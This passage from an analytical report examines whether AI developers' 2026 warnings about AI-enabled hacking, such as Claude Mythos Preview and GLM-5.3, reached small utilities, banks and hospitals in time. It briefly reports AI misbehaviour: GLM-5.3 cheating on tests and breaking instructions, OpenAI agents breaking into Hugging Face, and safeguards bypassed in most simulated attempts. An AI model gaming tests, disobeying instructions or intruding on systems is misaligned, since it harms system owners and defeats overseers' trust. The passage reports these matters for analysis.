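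The March cut ended federal support for threat analysis, help after attacks, and training. MS-ISAC's parent organization, the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, kept services running at a cost of about $1 million a month, then began charging fees based on each member's budget. *A Double Blow to America's Cyber Defense* puts the fee for a small district at around $1,495 a year, but its publisher, Security Careers Help, is a careers website and not the best authority.

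When its federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, which cut off nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left because it did not think membership was worth the money. Some of the lost members had probably made little use of the service, since the center first removed those that used it least.

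The center offers some help with fees. Governments with budgets under $25 million could apply for a free first year, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). But of the 1,592 members with budgets that small, only 254 were getting a free or discounted membership when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the decline. Federal cybersecurity grants couldn't be used for membership earlier in 2026, but now they can, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

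A state can also buy membership for every public body within it. A small town then does not have to pay the fee, but it still has to sign up. Texas made more than 6,000 bodies eligible this way, yet by June the fifteen statewide memberships had together added only 2,895 organizations. By November, sixteen states had such a membership.

The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* says organizations that don't pay for membership can still read security advisories, usually within 72 hours of members, and edited versions of finished threat reports about two weeks after members. They don't get the quick personal contact that members do. In March 2026, days after the conflict with Iran began, nearly 3,700 people joined an emergency MS-ISAC call. The next day the center identified likely targets and notified 57 organizations in under an hour, according to its *Advancing Collective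 Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community*.

The center argues in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the change has barely affected the quality of its threat intelligence. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the center still collects data from about 400,000 devices. The larger loss is that fewer places receive the intelligence.

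CISA might have filled some of the gap, but staff cuts and reorganized partnerships have left many state and local officials unsure how much they can rely on it. CISA says it communicates with them regularly and gives them free tools. According to Legis1, the proposed 2027 budget would cut about 65% of CISA's work with outside organizations, which includes helping utilities find their own weaknesses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in May that such cuts could limit federal support for water systems.

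### Attempts to reach them

Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to issue directives and guidance that would make security tools easier to get for state and local authorities and for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities" (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*). The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order also directed officials to look for grant money that could pay for using AI to find flaws. By early December there was no public count of how many hospitals, banks or utilities had received anything under the clause.

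Anthropic did not say how many of the roughly 150 organizations it added to Project Glasswing in June were in water, power or healthcare, and it has not published separate results for them. Many were vendors whose software other organizations use, so a small utility would benefit through its suppliers, if at all. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals to eventually need access to the most advanced security tools.

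On September 3, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Participants use OpenAI's technology to find, verify, prioritize and repair weaknesses. The partners plan to publish guidance and lessons. They did not say how many organizations would take part, and no results appeared to be public three months later. The most useful result would be the number of weaknesses that a town with no security staff had repaired, because Glasswing has already shown that weaknesses can be found much faster than they are repaired.

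The volunteer schemes have published better numbers. DEF CON Franklin recruited nearly 450 experts and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, had sent 27 of them to 21 utilities in seven states by the summer of 2026, when it was still working with six of the utilities. The volunteers changed default passwords, set up multi-factor authentication, mapped networks and wrote attack response plans, which almost none of the utilities had. Some utilities dropped out to deal with lead pipes or chemical pollution. The project has not published a measure of how much safer the others became. Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, also informally showed officials from neighboring towns how to set up the stronger logins she had learned about.

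In August the same project and the rural water association opened the Water Watch Center, which pays five security companies to monitor small utilities' networks at no charge to the utilities. If a company detects an attack or a weakness, it alerts the utility, which can fix the problem or ask for a volunteer. This helps even a utility that has never read a warning about AI. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that more than 100 systems had contacted the center by late November. That is about 0.2% of the utilities it was set up to serve, and some of them may not have monitoring yet.

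### One warning and a small waterworks

The table lists real events and, in the right-hand column, what a hypothetical water utility could have done after each one. The utility has two employees, supplies 1,500 people and belongs to no information-sharing center.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the waterworks could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Ask its suppliers whether they are checking their products |
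| May 13 | AISI reports that a newer version completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment | Find out which controllers are reachable from the internet |
| June 22 | Six cyber agencies advise taking systems offline where possible | Have its contractor disconnect the controllers |
| Late July | Attacks hit water systems in Minnesota and other states | Check for intruders, and run the pumps by hand if necessary |
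| August 7 | Free monitoring becomes available | Apply for it |

The waterworks would probably have missed the first two notices. The April announcement was about browsers and operating systems, and the second notice was on the website of a British testing institute, which few people who run a small-town pumping station read. The June advice was the first that the waterworks' staff could follow without understanding AI.

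The waterworks had about five weeks between that advice and the July attacks. If disconnecting the controllers takes two weeks, as in the earlier pump attack example, the warning came in time. Even if the warning had arrived two weeks late, the usual delay for a free MS-ISAC report, there would have been enough time. Disconnecting the controllers would have removed one of the weaknesses most often linked to the attacks, whether or not the attackers used AI. Replacing the controllers would have taken fourteen months, until August 2027.

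For this remedy, the waterworks needed someone to do the work more than it needed a faster alert. One of the two employees had to read the advice, call the contractor and find the money. They also had to accept that, without a remote connection, somebody has to drive to the pumping station when an alarm goes off at night. Speed matters more when a supplier issues an urgent patch, because attackers with AI can now turn a patch into a working attack very quickly, so a delay of 72 hours could be too long.

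Some proposals would fund the labor that small utilities lack. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Tisdale (2026) recommended a program of traveling cybersecurity advisers for rural water systems. Braun wants Congress to increase an existing federal contract with the rural water association, which would avoid setting up a new program. His grants cover the Water Watch Center's current work but not the tens of thousands of utilities he hopes to add. Either proposal would probably protect more small utilities than another alert service.

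### Protecting them through their vendors

Small organizations might also be safer if the companies that supply their technology acted on warnings in their place. This makes most sense for ordinary software. A community bank uses the same browsers and operating systems as JPMorganChase. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in one of these products, an automatic update can protect both banks, even if the community bank doesn't know about Mythos.

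Xie, an executive at the fraud-detection company DataVisor, thinks this is not enough. In *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers*, Xie points out that Glasswing's first group of about 50 organizations left out thousands of community banks, credit unions and payment companies. Xie wants FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing center, to tell small banks quickly about the flaws such models find, in enough detail for the banks to act.

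Xie is right that small banks shouldn't have to wait for the news. But until a patch exists, a bank that doesn't control the code can do little with the details of a flaw except switch off the affected system. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. It would be safer to send the details to the companies that run the banks' technology. The banks themselves need to know which services are affected, what to turn off in the meantime and when to expect a fix.

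A rural hospital is in a similar position with its records system, but may have to keep older medical equipment running after the maker has stopped supporting it. Vendors are also less help to water utilities. A controller may be too old for its maker to issue patches, or it may go without updates because no one remembers installing it. DEF CON Franklin also found that most of the free services that security companies offered water utilities were useless to them. One required an expensive device, and another produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret.

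Integrators may be the best vendors to warn, because they know the equipment and can reach it. If one integrator looks after 60 waterworks, a single call could get 60 sets of controllers disconnected. The same access makes the integrator a tempting target, since someone who broke into its network might reach all 60. In its next contract, a utility could ask the integrator to subscribe to warnings, respond within a set number of days, and close its remote connection when it isn't using it. A town with 1,500 residents has little bargaining power, so it would be better for a state or the rural water association to write those terms once for all utilities.

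### Defenders in poorer countries

Few of these channels extend to poorer countries. WaterISAC's members outside the US are in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the Netherlands, all rich countries. Anthropic did not list the countries in Glasswing's June expansion, so it is unclear whether any were poor. It said most of the new members provided critical infrastructure to many other countries, and that it intended to extend the program much further.

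Shared software can still protect people everywhere. A clinic in Malawi can install a browser update on the same day as a hospital in Ohio if it has a reliable connection and a version the maker still supports. A clinic that lacks either has no cheap substitute, while attackers' costs are about the same wherever the victim is.

Defenders abroad also have less reliable direct access to the strongest models, as the June shutdown and the UK banks' long wait for Mythos Preview showed. Countries with less influence in Washington can expect to wait longer. Their defenders can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but they need computers and skilled staff to do so.

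A plain warning is much easier to share than an AI model. Many countries have a national computer emergency response team, and a developer could send every team the same short notice on the day it briefs US officials. The teams would learn what kind of attack to expect and which systems to disconnect first. But a team of five responsible for a whole country would still have to choose whom to call.

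## Whether defenders can trust warnings from AI developers

A short notice to every national response team helps only if the recipients believe it. They have reason to doubt it, because the company warning them about a model usually also sells it.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to stay silent

A developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. The warning may build support for rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or for limits on the open-weight models that compete with the developer's paid service. It can also help the developer sell security products. In June 2026, Anthropic promoted its scanning product, Claude Security, in the same announcement that forecast that many rivals would soon have models like Claude Mythos Preview.

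Other incentives discourage developers from giving warnings. A warning can become evidence in a lawsuit or lead officials to restrict the model, as they did with two Anthropic models in June. A company that holds back a model because of its own warning also loses sales.

These pressures affect different kinds of warning, so they don't cancel out. Defenders should expect companies to overstate dangers that make the product look impressive, such as exceptional hacking skill, and to underreport those that don't, such as a tendency to ignore instructions. They also shouldn't take a developer's silence as evidence that a model is safe.

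### What a warning costs to fake

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it costs nothing, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A costly signal is more convincing because it would be too expensive for someone making a false claim. Suppose a developer gains *B* from being believed. A signal separates honest warnings from bluffs if it costs less than *B* for a developer with a dangerous model and more than *B* for one without.

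A press statement fails this test because both companies can issue one at little expense or risk, apart from the damage to their reputation if people later catch the bluff.

When a developer withholds a model, a defender has to ask what the developer could have earned by releasing it. Giving up revenue makes the developer's warning look much more convincing, but a company bluffing about a model that is mediocre or too expensive to run gives up less revenue than an honest company with an excellent model.

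An outside test is harder to fake, because a developer would have to deceive the testers or enlist their help to exaggerate its model's hacking ability. Hiding an ability is easier, because the developer could give the testers a weaker version of the model. A strong result from a government institute is therefore good evidence that the developer isn't exaggerating, but a weak result is less convincing evidence that the model lacks the ability.

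The best evidence for a warning is a flaw that someone else can check. A browser maker, for example, can confirm that a flaw is real by reproducing it. But reproducing it doesn't show how much people helped the model find it, or whether an older model could have found it too.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Skeptics of developers' warnings often cite OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on many subjects. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company released a much smaller version that day, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on November 5. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

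Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the danger. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen people discuss misuse but had found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

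The lack of evidence of misuse doesn't prove the fears were unfounded, because machine-written text is hard to spot and the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2 for most of those nine months. But no visible wave of fake news followed when two Brown University researchers published their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI accurately described what GPT-2 could write, but its warning about misuse was either wrong or early.

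Withholding GPT-2 was also a weak signal. OpenAI had no commercial product in early 2019, so the delay cost it little revenue, while the announcement brought it worldwide attention.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, the software developer swelljoe (2026) suspected in *Will It Mythos?* that the model was simply too expensive to offer widely. If so, Anthropic gave up little by withholding it. Two months later, the company publicly released a filtered version of its next model. That release is consistent with either a real safety concern in April or a shortage of computing power that had since eased.

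swelljoe's response was to build a test. It used nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found and asked whether other models could find them without being told where to look. Anyone could do this because Anthropic had published the details of repaired flaws.

A more widely cited challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models he tried spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A small open-weight model also worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, though most of the others missed some or all of it.

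The models had a lot of help, because Fort had picked out the right function and explained its context. He acknowledged that the test did not show they could find and exploit the flaw on their own. After a reader reported that one model still saw the flaw in the repaired code, Fort ran six models three times each on the flawed code and the repaired code. All six found the flaw every time in the flawed code, but only one reliably recognized that the repaired code was safe, and a volunteer maintainer would soon stop reading reports from the other five because of their false alarms.

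The exploit was harder still. Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests because the code took more than 1,000 bytes and the opening had room for only about 304. None of the small models produced this solution. Several suggested other methods that Fort found plausible but had not tried.

In a test with less help, described in *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a whole file and asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability in it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the dispute, concludes that without hints even leading models could not identify the flaws. Semgrep still told the models which file to search, which an attacker starting from a whole operating system would not know.

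AISLE's complete system did better than small models alone. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This supports his argument that the tools and expertise around a model matter as much as the model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that people in the dispute often confused. On about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

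Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Disclosures of serious flaws across 21 organizations in Project Glasswing were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's credits probably paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than those tools.

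Anthropic's warning was therefore well founded about exploits but less certain about the discovery of flaws. The critics' argument should not have reassured defenders, though, because if cheap models that anyone can download could find the same flaws, attackers already had that ability, and that part of the warning gave defenders no lead time.

### When others caught up

GPT-5.5 matched an early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests within weeks of the April announcement. Glasswing's partners had a later version that was much better at building exploits, which explains some of the disagreement about whether OpenAI had caught up.

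By August 12, a closed model had completed AISI's simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, one more than that later version of Mythos Preview. NIST did not name the model, which may have been Anthropic's. The clearest match from a rival is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released by September 4. Its exploits for previously unknown flaws are the same kind of evidence Anthropic had offered five months earlier.

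Open-weight models improved quickly over the summer. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June | 24% | UK and US institutes |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 32% | UK and US institutes |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 54.4% | Z.ai |
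| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | June | 78.0% | Z.ai |

The institutes and Z.ai may have run the test differently, so the size of the August jump is approximate. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about half of the 41 flaws.

Z.ai could also advertise a narrow win on CyberGym, another hacking test, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym close to its ceiling, where strong models get similar scores. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 probably still trailed Mythos Preview at building exploits.

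Anthropic was less cautious in September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic benefits from that comparison, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on that model.

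Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular's testers saw GLM-5.3 complete some multistage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests. GLM-5.3 can evidently do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, though probably less reliably.

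How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated network. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI also found a lag of about four months. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models. The government estimates are safer to rely on because they cover a wider range of tasks, including long attacks.

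### How the forecasts turned out

Developers' forecasts are easier to judge if they include a date, but most don't. The table also includes a July forecast from CSIS, a think tank that sells no AI models, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*.

| Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025: its upcoming models will reach High in biology | No date | OpenAI applied the label 29 days later as a precaution |
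| OpenAI, November 2025: models will reach High in hacking | "In the near future" | OpenAI applied the label in February 2026 as a precaution |
| Anthropic, June 2, 2026: many other companies will have Mythos-class models | December 2, 2026 to June 2, 2027 | OpenAI had one by September and Z.ai came close, but "many" is still open |
| CSIS, July 2026: China has similar models or soon will | Slightly less than a year | Nearly right within weeks, with GLM-5.3 |
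| Open letter, August 27, 2026: AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread | "In the coming months" | Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in November |

OpenAI's two forecasts are weak evidence that it can predict outside events, since OpenAI also decided when to apply the labels. Anthropic's June forecast is more useful because it gives a range of dates and its outcome depends on other companies. The first rival models arrived earlier than forecast. Anthropic also warned that other companies might release such models without safeguards against misuse, and this largely came true with GLM-5.3 in August.

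Forecasts of harm are much harder to check. In April, Anthropic said the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe", a claim that no outcome could disprove. A few weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of change. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

After a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people nicknamed "Black October", Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. The disclosures don't settle the matter, because they are partly a sign that defenders are doing their job by finding and publishing flaws.

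### The open letter of August 27

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published a letter, signed by more than 100 companies, warning that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco among the signers. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike and the payment companies Visa and Mastercard also signed.

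OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organization to treat security with the urgency of a live incident. It asks governments to fund defense, starting with essential services that lack staff or money, and to expand trusted access programs faster. It also asks security companies to help infrastructure operators install AI tools and check repairs.

Many signers would profit if people followed the letter's advice. AI developers would sell more access to their models, and security companies would sell more tools and services. Visa and Mastercard have less to sell and more to lose from attacks, so their signatures are somewhat better evidence of concern. But the letter commits signers to little. It calls for "significant funding" from AI companies without naming a sum, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* noted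 that it set no deadlines.

Parts of the letter don't fit the suspicion that its signers wanted to suppress competition. It calls the worldwide spread of hacking ability a possible "net positive", proposes no limits on open-weight models, and says no single company should control the future. It also advises defenders to use cheaper models for most scanning and save the most advanced ones for the hardest problems. This advice agrees with Fort's view and could reduce the leading developers' sales.

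A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report about a July incident in which its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to an independent assessment that TechInformed cites. OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The letter does not mention the break-in. The admission deserves more trust than the letter because it gave customers and regulators a reason to think less of OpenAI.

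### The cost of false alarms and of disbelief

A defender can act on a warning without fully believing it. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the loss from the attack multiplied by the chance that the precaution will prevent that attack.

If an attack would cost a waterworks $500,000, spending $5,000 to disconnect its pump controllers is worthwhile if the chance of preventing an attack is above 1%. Spending $200,000 to replace the controllers is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. A press statement from a company with something to sell might justify disconnecting the controllers. Before replacing them, the manager should want an outside test on similar equipment or confirmation of a flaw from the controllers' maker.

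False alarms still do damage. A two-person utility that spends a month on an imaginary danger neglects real ones. Staff who have been through a few false alarms will take the next warning less seriously, even if it comes from a different company.

If a developer exaggerates one warning, defenders may ignore the next, even if it is accurate. Ignoring an accurate warning can do much more harm than acting on a false one, but the harm falls on the hospital or utility that did nothing, and often on its patients or customers. The developer that exaggerated may lose nothing, so developers have too little reason to be careful unless people keep a public record of what each one predicted.

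Even an accurate warning can look like a false alarm if defenders repair the flaws in time and no attack follows. Publishing details of the repaired flaws helps outsiders tell the two apart, because they can test whether the attack would have worked on the old version of the software.

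## Which warnings arrived in time to change preparations

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a warning that arrived in time to change preparations. Defenders began making changes before attackers had a comparable model, though many had not finished by then. Supervisors warned banks about deepfakes only after deepfake fraud had begun. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the cryptography warning came early enough.

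### Seven warnings compared

In this table, "operators" are the organizations that had to prepare. Dates marked "estimate" rely on the open-weight lag.

| Warning | When the developer knew | Who heard first | When operators heard | What they could do | What they did | When attackers had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | Unknown (many toolmakers) | The public, March 2023 | October to November 2024 | Replace voice and video checks | Some banks dropped voice checks | By March 2023 |
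| OpenAI's biology forecast | By June 18, 2025 | The public | June 18, 2025 | Review outbreak plans, test DNA screening | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's December hacking forecast | By December 10, 2025 | The public | December 10, 2025 | Improve monitoring, limit what one password unlocks | Unknown | August 2026 (estimate) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By February 24, 2026 | US officials and partners, dates unknown | April 7, 2026 | Scan code if they had access, otherwise patch faster | Partners found over 10,000 serious flaws and fixed some | Late August 2026, nearly |
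| GLM-5.3 | Unknown | Selected security partners | August 14, 2026 | Disconnect exposed systems | Unknown | Late August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 7, 2026 | Unknown | August 7, 2026 | Patch within hours, retire old systems | Unknown | January to March 2027 (estimate) |
| Older cryptography | Unknown ("recent months") | US government, date unknown | December 2, 2026 | List affected systems and migrate | Some large technology companies sped up | Unknown |

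No clear public record shows what operators changed in response to four of the seven warnings. They may have done a good deal, since banks and hospitals rarely announce changes to their defenses.

### Deepfake fraud

Criminals could get usable voice-cloning tools by March 20, 2023, at the latest. New York's letter reached banks 576 days (about 19 months) after that date, and FinCEN's alert reached them 604 days (about 20 months) after it. Neither warning arrived in time, however quickly a bank could adapt.

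A late warning can still shorten how long a bank is exposed. Suppose a bank needs a year to replace voice checks with security keys. If it started when New York's letter arrived, it would finish in October 2025, after 31 months of exposure. Starting in March 2023 would have reduced that to 12 months.

Some banks have since dropped voice checks, but it is hard to credit the advisories, because a bank losing money to cloned voices has a reason to act anyway.

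### Mythos Preview

The answer for Mythos depends on when attackers got an equivalent model and how quickly users install patches. A patch protects a user in time if

release date of the patch + installation time < date attackers have the model

A browser that updates itself might take about three days to install an update, though this is an assumption. For slower systems, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Firms have the most reason to patch those quickly, so other flaws may well take longer.

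The next table gives the last day a maintainer could have released a patch in time. The four-month and seven-month lags run from the April 7 announcement. If they ran from Anthropic's first internal use, those dates would be six weeks earlier.

| When attackers have an equivalent | Users install in 3 days | Users install in 87 days |
|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2026 (four-month lag) | August 4 | May 12 |
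| About August 28, 2026 (GLM-5.3's weights) | August 25 | June 2 |
| November 7, 2026 (seven-month lag) | November 4 | August 12 |
| June 2, 2027 (end of Anthropic's forecast) | May 30, 2027 | March 7, 2027 |

Anthropic says that by May 22 maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported. If attackers got the capability with GLM-5.3 and users took 87 days to install patches, maintainers had to release them by June 2 to protect those users. That was 11 days after Anthropic's count, so about six in seven of the flaws were probably still unpatched at the deadline.

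The result looks better assuming attackers had to wait until November and users installed patches in three days. By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard showed patches for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, or 12%, up from 6% in May.

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, although some are duplicates or false alarms.

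These figures leave out the companies best placed to act. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program, which excludes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox by May 22, well before any date in the three-day column.

The warning therefore came in time for products with paid engineers and automatic updates, but too late for most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in volunteer-run software on machines that people update every few months. It may have come too late for anyone to prepare against some attackers, because CSIS noted in July that China might already have had similar models. But an attacker with such a model still has to find the same flaw, so an unpatched flaw doesn't always lead to an attack.

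Slow installation carries a second risk because attackers can use AI to turn a patch into an exploit. A user who takes 87 days to install a patch may spend most of that time exposed to an attack that the patch made easier. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that public clues about a flaw can be enough for an AI agent to work out the details, which makes secrecy less useful.

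### Cryptography

We can't yet tell whether the cryptography warning arrived in time, because nobody has published when the companies made their discoveries or when attackers might repeat them. It is still possible to work out how much lead time different defenders need.

| Defender | Expected finish | Lead time needed from December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | End of June 2027 | 7 months |
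| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | 49 months |
| A hospital converting 200 of its 1,000 devices a year | End of 2031 | 60 months |

The hospital is the invented one from the earlier example. If the companies made the discovery in October 2026 and a rival needed four to seven months to repeat it, attackers could have it between February and May 2027. Even Anthropic and OpenAI would not have finished by then. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from hacking tests and may be a poor guide to advanced mathematics. Officials, who know the details, don't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

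### What security chiefs changed

Security budgets barely changed in the months after the Mythos announcement. *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of more than 500 security executives by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. The average security budget grew 5% in 2026, compared with 4% in 2025. According to *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026), the median budget did not grow, since 45% of respondents had flat budgets and 10% had cuts. Government and nonprofit organizations averaged 1% growth.

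Companies may have set those budgets before April, so 2027 will be a fairer test. In the same survey, 64% expected an increase next year. But a survey by the consulting firm BCG in March, before the Mythos announcement, found that over 80% of about 300 security leaders were already raising budgets into 2027. Next year's increases will therefore be weak evidence of the warning's effect. The two samples differ, so the lower figure in the later survey doesn't mean that enthusiasm fell.

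Security chiefs changed what they wanted to buy. In the IANS survey, 69% named AI as a priority for new spending, though they could choose several priorities. Software's share of the average budget rose from 29% to 35%, while the share for staff fell from 39% to 37%. Some of this change comes from a new category in the survey. If the trend is real, it is an odd response to Glasswing, where there were too few people to check and repair flaws.

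Software makers released more patches. Microsoft's September update fixed more than 900 vulnerabilities, according to Alspach (2026), in *Accenture Cyber Exec*. In May, Anthropic said that companies were rolling out patched software "much more quickly", but its examples were larger releases and faster work by the makers, which don't show how soon a hospital installed the updates. The Moody's median is a single figure, so it can't show whether users were slower before April.

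Large companies often leave known flaws unpatched. *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026) summarizes a survey of 1,300 security leaders by Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software. Two-thirds of those at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their organizations did this at least sometimes, against 27% at companies with under $250 million. Smaller companies may know about fewer of their flaws. Large companies mainly blamed disruption to operations (48%) and competing business priorities (46%), while 59% of smaller ones had trouble testing patches.

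In the same survey, 93% of respondents worried that they could not repair flaws fast enough to stop AI-driven attacks. Another warning would do little for people who are already worried but can't shut down a payment system for an afternoon to repair it.

New security controls take even longer than patches. Most organizations need six months or more to introduce them, according to a Cisco survey of 8,000 security professionals (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most organizations need six months or longer*). A company that started on April 7 and took six months would have finished on October 7, almost six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Cisco sells security products and the answers are self-reported, but the figure fits the slow progress elsewhere.

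### What would have happened anyway

Companies had good reasons to improve their defenses even without Mythos. The discovery and exploitation of flaws were already surging before Anthropic announced the model, according to a report by the patching company Action1 (covered in Scroxton 2026, *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report*). One industry estimate puts the rise in operations by attackers using AI at about 89% in 2025. Any improvement since April has to be compared with that trend, and most surveys don't include such a comparison.

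Interviews in Alspach's *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (2026) give some idea of what the warning added. Companies had already begun to check continuously which weaknesses an attacker could actually reach, and Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security says Mythos is "fast tracking" that shift. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture estimates that about 80% of early conversations with clients were about patching faster, and that about 80% now concern rethinking their whole approach. Both men work for companies that sell this kind of help, and Lewkowicz's percentages are impressions.

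A warning's effect is easier to identify when defenders did something they could not have done without it. Glasswing's partners could scan their code with Mythos Preview only because Anthropic gave them access. Anthropic reports that one partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Eurozone banks wrote action plans by October 31 because their supervisor ordered them to.

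The warning doesn't account for every repair, since older models might have found some of the flaws and some of the eurozone banks would have replaced their old systems eventually. But it probably brought this work forward by months, which matters when the lead time is also measured in months.

### Attacks on flaws that AI found

VulnCheck tracks 442 flaws that Anthropic's models discovered, and attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of them. So far, then, there is little sign that repairs are coming too late. One of the two is a critical flaw in Ghost, software for publishing websites, that let someone without a password read a site's database.

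The count doesn't show whether those attackers used AI, or whether they found the flaws themselves or learned of them from the published fixes. It also doesn't cover flaws that attackers discovered with their own models and kept secret. Those flaws would be the strongest evidence that a warning had come too late, but they are the least likely to appear in a public catalog.

The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that the lack of evidence on actual misuse is now the most important gap. Governments and developers have focused on testing what models can do, and they know much less about how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities and how much harm results.

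No single observer can fill the gap. Suppose criminals use a model to break into a hospital:

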